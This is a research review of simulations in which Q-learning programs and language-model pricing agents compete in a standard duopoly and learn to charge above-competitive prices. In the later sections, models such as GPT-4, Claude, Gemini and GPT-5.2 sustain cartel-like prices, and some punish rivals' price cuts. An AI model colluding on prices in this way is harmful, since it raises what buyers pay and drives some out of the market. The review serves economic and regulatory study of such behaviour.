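The outcome that a model is meant to predict needs careful definition. Wozny and colleagues call Kyoto a failure, citing emission increases of 25% in Canada, 14% in Japan and 8.4% in the United States. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), by Shishlov and colleagues, found that all 36 full participants complied, although nine needed to buy credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. A model could therefore predict emissions correctly and compliance wrongly, or the reverse. Compliance in Eastern Europe is also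 weak evidence about bargaining, because emissions there had fallen sharply when communist-era industry collapsed.

The simulation should at least beat a simple forecast in which every country's emissions continue their earlier trend. It should also predict the outcome of a second treaty without being refitted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, would be a good choice because it restricted trade in those chemicals with nonmembers. Almost every country joined. However, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, so researchers would have to account for the difference in cost before crediting the trade restrictions with the high membership. If the model predicted both Montreal's near-universal membership and the defections from Kyoto, there would be some reason to trust its account of climate clubs.

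Modellers could test their simulations against the European Union's carbon border tariff, which was due to take effect in 2026, by predicting which exporting countries will introduce their own carbon prices in response. They could publish these predictions before anyone knows the outcome, as Pichler and colleagues did for British output in 2020.

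## Simulated price competition between Q-learning algorithms

The learning agents in RICE-N represent governments, which do not develop their strategies over millions of identical rounds. Pricing software can learn that way, so the transfer of simulation results to real markets depends less on how well the agents imitate people than on whether real pricing programs face similar competitors and buyers and have as long to learn.

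In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competition between two pricing programs. They reported that the programs settled on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than rivals would set if each maximised its profit in a single round. The programs also seemed to keep prices high by punishing any seller that cut its price. Later researchers have reproduced the high prices many times but disagree about the punishment.

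### Why sellers undercut each other

In the simulated market, two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same moment. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 represents buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. A smaller number would make buyers switch more readily to the cheaper one. Each unit costs the seller 1, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists often fit this type of formula to real industries, but Calvano and colleagues chose these numbers without calibrating them to any market.

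If both sellers charge 1.473, neither can gain by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is 1.925. The formula gives these profits, with seller 1's first:

| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1.925** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Seller 1 charges 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

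This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the low price counts as defection. Each seller earns about 50% more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. If its rival stays at the high price of 1.925, a seller earns more by cutting to 1.66, for a profit of 0.41, than by cutting all the way to the low price.

The monopoly price costs buyers more than it earns the sellers. At the competitive price, 94% of potential buyers buy something, but at the monopoly price only 73% do. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay, falls by 0.39 per potential buyer, while the sellers' joint profit rises by only 0.23. The difference is lost because some people no longer buy a product they value at more than it costs to make.

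### Two programs with 3,375 numbers each

Each seller in the experiment is a Q-learning program, which uses the same update rule as the agents in Gathering but keeps its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. In each period it chooses one of 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The table holds 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state.

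With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the update rule becomes:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next state)

Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best estimate in the next state is 6.40. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40), or 6.06. The other 3,374 estimates don't change.

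To explore, the program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the program chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. Training ends when both programs' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The programs are given no information about demand and can communicate only through their prices.

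### How high the prices go

The collusion index places an outcome between competition and monopoly:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The price index rises linearly from 0 at the competitive price of 1.473 to 1 at the monopoly price of 1.925. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran a replication with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and found an average index of 0.668, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.775.

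Calvano and colleagues used profits instead of prices in the same formula and found an average of 85% over 1,000 sessions. The two results are closer than they look. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns 0.322, which is 86% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly profit. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so sellers can get most of the gain from collusion without charging that price.

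Prices also stay high under many changes to the simulation. When Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the average profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and just under 60% when one seller entered and left the market at random. Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) found high prices when sellers took turns to set them, although prices increasingly moved in cycles when the programs had more prices to choose from.

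The size of the price grid matters more in the replication. With 15 prices, a run of two million periods visits each entry in the table about 600 times on average. With 100 prices, the table has a million entries and the average falls to two visits. The index fell to 0.24 with 100 prices and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues fill the table at the start with the profits a seller would earn against a rival that chooses prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.24. If the replication used the same starting values, its programs may have kept the price they began with, in which case the index would not reflect learned cooperation. Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until behaviour was stable and still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

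### The case for learned punishment

Economists usually use the word "collusion" only for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first program returned to its own learned strategy after that period.

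When one seller cut its price, the rival typically cut its own in the next period, and both prices returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. For example, when both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54. The seller that cut first gained for one period but lost more in the price war that followed. Its total discounted profit fell by 3% to 4% on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

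Two other results support this reading. Programs that gave little weight to future profits charged much lower prices, as expected if future punishment keeps prices high. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain was only 16%. Small price cuts also led to disproportionately large price wars. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers went down to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would not first move further from it.

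The replication found the same basic pattern. The rival's price fell after the forced cut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The cut brought an average gain of 0.035 in the first period and a discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped the trained programs from learning any further and audited their strategies.

### Price rises cause the same price war

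If a program retaliates to punish undercutting, it has no obvious reason to do so when its rival raises its price, because the increase sends it more customers. The auditors forced one program to charge the monopoly price for a period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then climbed back. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response in this simulated market.

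The price war is therefore not a specific response to being undercut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion* that this alone does not rule out punishment. In a "grim trigger" strategy, a standard example in game theory, a seller returns to the competitive price for good after any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. But Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

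The auditors also matched each program with a scripted rival that played grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the rival and so permanently lost its cooperation. These programs evidently had no general ability to recognise a rival that punishes. But they were frozen and could not learn about a new rival, so the result does not show whether they had learned to respond to the partner they trained with.

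### Returning to the old price proves little

Once learning stops, each program is a fixed list of 225 responses, one for each possible pair of prices. Each pair of prices therefore leads to exactly one next pair, so the sellers must eventually repeat a pair, and from then on they stay at the same prices or go around the same cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, the final prices or cycle were the same from all 225 starting points. Prices in those cases would return to their old level or cycle after any disturbance.

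To see how much of this comes from training, the auditors ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random tables contain no learned punishment, yet they return to their earlier prices in most trials, so a return alone is not enough to identify a punishment scheme. Training did make returns faster and more reliable, which shows that the programs learned something about getting back to high prices. The auditors also hand-wrote two punishing strategies in a table of the same size, and both worked as intended. The small memory therefore cannot explain why the programs did not learn one.

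The comparison with random tables also weakens the argument based on small price cuts. Responses to neighbouring prices in a table can be unrelated, so a small cut may make prices fall far before they recover, even if neither algorithm is punishing the other.

The two research groups largely agree on the facts. Calvano and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that in 92% of their sessions, prices returned to the same level from every starting point. They interpreted this as the ability to restart cooperation after a price war, while the auditors interpret it as a property of the two tables.

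### Pairing strangers

A general strategy for collusion should work with other partners. To test whether the programs had learned one, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took frozen programs from different training runs and paired them at random 2,000 times. The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. Programs failed to cooperate with new partners even when both came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The high price therefore depended on pairing two particular Q-tables that had been trained together.

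Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found a similar breakdown with 20 possible prices. They attribute it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted so closely to the behaviour of its single training partner that it did badly against others.

Rematching programs would disrupt high prices only temporarily if firms let them keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs in 2020, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose to somewhat below its old level. Relearning took less than a tenth of the original training time. The initial fall is consistent with the audit, since two sellers charging 1.53 would have a profit gain of about 22%.

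If relearning takes 30,000 periods, the disruption lasts about three weeks when a period is a minute and more than three years when it is an hour. A period cannot be much shorter than the time buyers need to react, because the program learns from the sales that follow a price change. Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms would accept so much learning in a live market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs that received only their own last price as input, not their rival's. In markets with higher costs, these programs reached high profits and kept them when paired with programs they had not trained with. Once learning is switched off, a program that does not receive its rival's price cannot respond to a price cut, so retaliation does not explain these profits. The researchers conclude that authorities should watch for firms coordinating the design of their software, for example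 by agreeing on what information it uses.

### The best deviation

Calvano and colleagues test a seller that departs from its learned strategy for one period and then resumes it. A smarter seller might depart from it in every period. Once its partner's table is frozen, a seller faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states, so a computer can calculate the most profitable sequence of prices exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 programs. Switching to the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 programs were already following their best plan.

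A price cut can be unprofitable for one period but profitable as part of a longer plan. As a hypothetical example, suppose both sellers charge 1.775 and one cuts its price to 1.66. The other seller's table keeps its price at 1.775 after this cut, but the first seller's own table responds to the new pair of prices by lowering its price to 1.47, which starts a price war. The one-period test therefore records a loss. If the first seller had stayed at 1.66, it would have earned 0.350 per period instead of 0.322, or about 9% more, for as long as the other seller kept charging 1.775.

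In the actual experiments, too, the seller that cut its price usually took part in the price war. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this seller was anticipating its punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud retrained one program while its colluding partner stayed fixed, and the retrained program learned to exploit the partner. This supports the audit, since a program cannot learn to exploit a partner whose punishments make every deviation unprofitable. Courthoud proposes such retraining as a way for authorities to detect collusion.

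The calculation rules out full deterrence in the audited pairs, although the partner's response still makes most one-period price cuts unprofitable. If the partner always charged 1.775, the best undercut would raise profit by only about 10%. Some of the larger gains must therefore come from steering the partner towards higher prices, or from pairs in which one seller was earning a small share of the profit.

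The result is hard to reconcile with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and that programs lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not playing a best response. The auditors think this calculation considered only single departures from the usual prices, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy.

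Training may account for part of the difference. The auditors stopped after two million periods and reset the prices every 10,000 periods, while Calvano and colleagues trained without resets until behaviour was stable. When the auditors retrained five pairs under the original procedure, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. This is still far more than 0.2%, but five pairs are a small sample. Running the audit's calculation on a large set of programs trained by the original code would largely settle the question.

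den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had already challenged the logic of the one-period test. They simplified the market to two prices, so that they could analyse the possible strategies directly, and showed that strategies that are not collusive can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. The test can therefore reveal a pattern that punishment would produce, but it cannot prove that punishment is what sustains the high prices.

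The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, adds the practical objection that the two firms in the experiment adopt the same algorithm at the same time, with identical settings and price lists, although one of them could earn more with a different pricing rule. The paper argues that such close coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already forbids. It also argues that authorities have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel or program them to collude.

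### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion "genuine" if sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a price cut, and "spurious" if they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. They were responding partly to the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who had found high prices among Q-learning programs for which collusion made no sense. Some of those programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish a rival's price cut. Others were set to maximize only current profit, so the threat of future punishment could not deter them.

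Calvano and colleagues traced these results to how the programs explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial estimates far too high. A program then tries one price, earns less than estimated, and moves to another whose estimate is still too high. This makes it explore without random choices, but it may stop too early. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market where the products were identical, each unit cost 1 and buyers would pay up to 2. Programs without memory settled well above cost when they started with high estimates, but almost always reached 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored randomly.

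With memory and random exploration, prices were low when the programs gave little weight to future profits, but profits exceeded 80% of the monopoly level when that weight was high enough. This is probably the best remaining evidence for genuine collusion, because the high prices disappear when punishment becomes impossible or irrelevant. The audit did not test this because it used only a discount factor of 0.95.

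The evidence has other possible explanations, though. Memory lets a program punish, but it also gives two programs many more states in which their Q-tables can settle into a joint pricing pattern. The discount factor affects learning as well as patience. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that the profit gain rose slightly when they lowered an already low discount factor further, and they attributed this to its effect on the speed of learning.

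Asker and colleagues also changed the learning rule. A standard program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If it has the demand formula and its rival's price, it can also calculate what the other 14 prices would have earned and update all 15 estimates at once. This can correct underestimates of the profit from lower prices, which could otherwise persist because the program never tries those prices. According to den Boer and colleagues, updating all the estimates led to competitive prices, which suggests that high prices can depend on a fairly crude way of learning.

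Calvano and colleagues reply that programs using the faster learning rule need market information that ordinary Q-learning doesn't, and that what they learn depends on the information their designers supply. Asker and colleagues built their programs on the assumption that rivals would behave competitively, which should make collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues say that patient programs with memory still learned to collude. If so, the faster learning rule removes spurious collusion more reliably than genuine collusion.

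Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, review the wider literature and conclude that there is no settled way to identify collusion between learning programs. High prices may come from a retaliation rule or from two programs adapting to each other. The difference matters less to buyers, who pay about 1.775 either way, than to a competition authority choosing a remedy. The authority could look for a retaliation rule in a program's code or behaviour, but if the programs have adapted to each other, inspecting either one alone may reveal nothing, and the authority would have to test them together.

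Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could, in principle, demand a firm's pricing software and run it in a simulation of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. They would need to calibrate the simulation to that industry's costs and demand, since the standard duopoly is not calibrated this way. Data from actual markets can show whether margins rose after firms adopted pricing software, but usually not why.

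### Faster learning with neural networks

Q-learning needs so many periods that its relevance to real sellers is doubtful. At one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, therefore tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same duopoly. Soft actor-critic uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. When it learns about one price, it also revises its estimates for similar prices, and it can choose any price in the range instead of one of 15.

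The programs reached profits above the competitive level within 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices are set hourly. The average profit gain was about 30%, much less than the 85% for Q-learning, and individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%. Frick estimates that sellers choosing prices at random would have a gain of 40%, so a positive gain is only weak evidence that sellers have learned to cooperate.

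One-period price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. They had been unprofitable in 41% of tests earlier, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Near that level a price cut is unprofitable even if nobody retaliates, so the percentage alone cannot measure learned punishment. Frick does find a consistent pattern of price wars and recovery in the 36% of cases, but those cases were selected because the price cut was unprofitable. In the others, cutting the price typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, which gave the algorithms little incentive to abandon their high prices.

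Frick also mentions another method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. Its programs charged high prices whatever their rival did. By the economists' definition this is not collusion, and a rival could easily exploit it by undercutting, but buyers would pay the high prices until one did. Some newer simulations use language models as sellers, which avoids training from scratch.

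### Two routes to high profits in securities trading

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate a securities market in which learning programs act as speculators with private information about an asset's value. If the asset is underpriced, each speculator can profit by buying it, but heavy buying raises the price and reveals the information, which leaves less profit for all the speculators. Trading cautiously is therefore a form of cooperation among them. It harms the wider market because prices then contain less information about assets' value.

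The simulated speculators learned to hold back and earned supracompetitive profits without communicating. Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In the first, speculators trade cautiously until the price moves so much that one of them has probably traded too heavily, then all trade aggressively for a while, which resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues described. This strategy works only if there is limited random trading by other market participants, because otherwise speculators can infer little from a large price movement about what the other speculators have done.

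The second route, biased learning, persists in noisier markets. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 2, while an aggressive one earns 12 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. A program with a learning rate of 0.15 correctly estimates the aggressive trade at 3. After one loss, its estimate falls to 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × (−6), or 1.65. This is below the cautious trade's 2, so the program stops trading aggressively and gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. If it had overestimated the aggressive trade, it would have kept making it, and the results would have corrected the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. When all the speculators learn this way, they become too cautious, and their joint profits rise.

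A market regulator that looked only for retaliation could detect the first route but would miss the second. More random exploration late in training would help the programs correct the second kind of error, but the firms would have little reason to add it, since it would cost them money and the error raises all their profits.

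## Price competition between language models

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets and may need more than a million periods to settle on a price. A language model can choose a plausible price in its first period because its training text includes material about costs, customers and competition. This removes the need for slow learning, which was one of the main reasons to doubt that pricing software could learn to collude in practice.

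Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if sellers change prices every hour.

### How a language model sets a price

Each period, the program sends the model a new prompt containing the seller's goal (to maximise long-run profit), the unit cost, and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also lists both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the seller's own sales and profits. It does not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival is software. The sellers can communicate only through their prices.

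The model retains nothing between calls, so it writes two short files, one with plans and one with insights, and the program copies them into the next prompt. Each reply contains the model's observations, new text for both files, and a price. The model itself does not change during the experiment, so whatever it learns about the market is in the price history and the notes.

When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased both note files after every period. They had also tried four other models as sole sellers, and none found the monopoly price. The first evidence of collusion therefore came from the only one of the five models that could find the monopoly price when selling alone.

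### One sentence in the instructions

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last lines of their opening paragraph. One told the model not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

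The second prompt gave the model no new information. When asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 under each prompt. The sentence seems to have changed which information the model used, much as the layout of a character description changed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some of the models' notes contained warnings against starting a price war, which suggests one reason for the high prices. To test this, the researchers went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot explain both results. The sentences did affect prices, but the effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the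 competitive and monopoly prices.

### Sellers with different goals or data

Competing firms are unlikely to give their software identical instructions. When Fish and colleagues gave their two prompts to different sellers, both sellers still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the profit-focused prompt charged more than its rival but earned less.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied differences in patience and in access to data. They start from a condition for lasting collusion. Let D be the profit from undercutting a rival once, C the profit when both sellers charge the high price, N the competitive profit, and ρ the probability that the rival notices the cut. Each seller's discount factor must then be at least

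(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the standard duopoly, if the high price is the monopoly price and the low price is the competitive one, a seller's profit per period is 0.338 when both charge the high price (C), 0.223 when both charge the low price (N), and 0.368 when it alone charges the low price (D). The lowest discount factor at which a seller does better by keeping the high price is 0.21 if the rival always notices a cut and 0.72 if it notices one in ten. If the rival never notices, this threshold is 1, and no seller is patient enough to keep the high price.

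The main experiments used a model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A patient seller's prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95, and a short-sighted seller's prompt gave 0. In the test of data access, one seller did not receive its rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues then repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices, with the difference from the competitive price in brackets:

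| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek, 32 billion | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. But in the DeepSeek results on patience, the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly midway between the 22% of two patient sellers and the 0% of two short-sighted ones. A short-sighted seller therefore lowers prices, but the difference in patience may have no effect of its own. The researchers also did not test a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices, so the fall to 7% in the data experiment may come from there being less data in the market rather than from its unequal distribution.

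The GPT-5-mini results weaken the conclusion further, because differences between the sellers lowered prices, as they did with DeepSeek, but brought profits closer to what a successful cartel would earn. Two patient sellers charge 2.31, far more than a monopolist would, and drive away so many buyers that each earns only about 0.24, barely above the competitive profit. If both sellers charge the average price in the mixed pairs, each earns about 0.33 when patience differs and 0.32 when data differ, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34.

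GPT-5-mini also responded oddly to its instructions. A seller that cares only about current profit should charge about 1.47 in this market, but the short-sighted pairs settled on prices near cost. Patient pairs did the same when Keppo and colleagues told them to avoid collusion. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would choose to tell their models to avoid collusion.

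Banning collusion in the prompt may not work in other settings. *Institutional AI* (2026) examines language models that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that study, but an outside enforcement system did.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient DeepSeek sellers. They report that the price lift rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compared all these prices with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the comparison understates the lift in larger markets. The demand formula gives the right benchmarks:

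| Sellers | Final price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported lift | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price. At the price four sellers reached, each would earn about 57% of the extra profit that a monopoly brings, close to the 56% that Calvano and colleagues found for four Q-learning programs. With five sellers, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so the typical price was probably higher. Adding a fourth and fifth seller made collusion harder, but prices remained above the competitive level.

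### Markets with several different models

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, replacing one of the two DeepSeek sellers with a smaller version of the same model hardly lowered the price, which stayed 21% above the competitive level. Replacing it with a trained Q-learning program brought the price down almost to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two kinds of algorithm. But Q-learning programs also fail to cooperate with other Q-learning programs they have not trained with, so an unfamiliar partner could explain much of the result.

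Lee tested the mixing of models directly, in September 2026. Each market had four sellers, run by the cheapest available models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit:

| Four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Markets that settled |
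|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets have the lowest profits but the highest prices. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and sellers lost customers, so an authority that measured only profits would mistake these markets for competitive ones.

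Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Lee reports a similar result for the pairs in *Institutional AI*. The outcome depended on which models were present. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped changing them, so markets that started at higher prices tended to end at higher prices. The seven individual effects of mixing are uncertain because none passed Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The best supported is the fall in the market with one seller of each kind.

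Given these results, algorithmic diversity, which Keppo and colleagues suggest as a policy, looks unreliable. In Lee's simulation, a regulator that required two of four DeepSeek sellers to switch to Gemini would have raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82.

In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged less on average (1.79, against Gemini's 1.85) and earned more. Across all its markets, after the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it.

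### Forcing a seller to cut its price

High prices count as collusion only if sellers punish undercutting, and Fish and colleagues looked for this in their price records. With the profit-focused prompt, a seller's price tended to be 0.10 lower when its rival's previous price had been 1.00 lower. The researchers interpreted this as consistent with reward and punishment.

A seller that maximises only its current profit would also follow a rival's price cut part of the way. In the standard duopoly, its best price is 1.66 if the rival charges 1.92 and 1.47 if the rival charges 1.47. It would therefore follow about 40% of a cut from 1.92 to 1.47, so a response has to be larger than that to count as punishment.

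Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measure how a seller responds to a rival's price cut. They copy a running market, including the sellers' notes, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any later difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in the models' output. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81, the forced price is 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has followed the whole cut.

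Of nine untrained pricing agents that were not told to punish price cuts, only GPT-5.2 did. Tran and Yu ran it with Fish and colleagues' profit-focused prompt and note files. It matched a rival's price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched 37% of it. Under the same protocol, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss models priced near the competitive level. A short-sighted version of one of them reproduced the pattern in the price records, with a coefficient of 0.21, although it had no reason to care about future punishment.

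In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tested the same model in February 2026 and found an average price of 1.79 over 21 runs, which looks more collusive. Yet the average profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, when it would have been 89% if both sellers had charged 1.79 in every run. Prices must therefore have varied widely between runs or between sellers, which fits the uneven sessions Tran and Yu observed.

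Their test does not overturn the original GPT-4 result, because they did not test GPT-4 and their sessions lasted 100 to 150 periods instead of 300. They also could not show that undercutting GPT-5.2 was unprofitable, only that it was not clearly profitable.

Tran and Yu's clearest evidence that prices alone cannot identify collusion comes from small language models they trained further with reinforcement learning. One model trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. A seller in the first pair could gain by cutting its price by 10%, because its rival did not react, but a seller in the second pair lost because its rival matched the cut. Training against the undercutting rival produced pairs that enforced the high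 price in only four of nine runs, and never against cuts of 5% or less. Since 2.00 is above the monopoly price, both sellers earn more after a small cut that the rival matches.

### Choosing an algorithm as a game

A firm can also respond to a rival by changing its software. In Fish and colleagues' study, two sellers with the profit-focused prompt earn more than two with the other prompt, but in a mixed pair the seller with the other prompt earns more. Predicting whether a firm would switch therefore requires comparing its profit in every possible pairing.

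Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) build such a comparison in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They train many pricing strategies and group them by how well each cooperates with its training partner and withstands a rival that tries to exploit it. Each firm then chooses a group and a rule for adjusting the strategy during play. The researchers simulate matches between these choices to fill in a payoff table, then look for its Nash equilibria.

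When the firms had equal costs, each type of algorithm tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. This partly answers the objection that two firms would never adopt software that colludes. But a game can have several equilibria, so firms would not necessarily end up at a collusive one. With Q-learning, unequal costs made collusion much weaker once firms could choose their strategies, whereas earlier studies with identical algorithms had found that collusion survived unequal costs. Shorter matches also weakened collusion.

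The language models' behaviour depended on the history they received before the match. Models given a more collusive history tended to return to high prices even after a rival had exploited them. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats of punishment between the trained strategies, so something other than the price wars in the standard theory may sustain the collusive equilibria.

### Which findings carry over to other models

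Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, as researchers have observed with GPT-4, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, and models from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. However, the gpt-oss models stayed near competitive prices, as did half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets. Instructions influence prices across model generations, but the effect of a particular instruction varies. A discount factor of 0 brought one model's prices to the competitive level and another's almost to cost, while GPT-4 did not respond to a milder request to prefer earlier profits.

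The figures of 22%, 10% and 7% come from one DeepSeek model in a two-seller market. Lee's ranking of models covers the cheapest versions on sale in September 2026, tested with one prompt and four sellers. So far, the only evidence of punishment by an untrained model comes from GPT-5.2.

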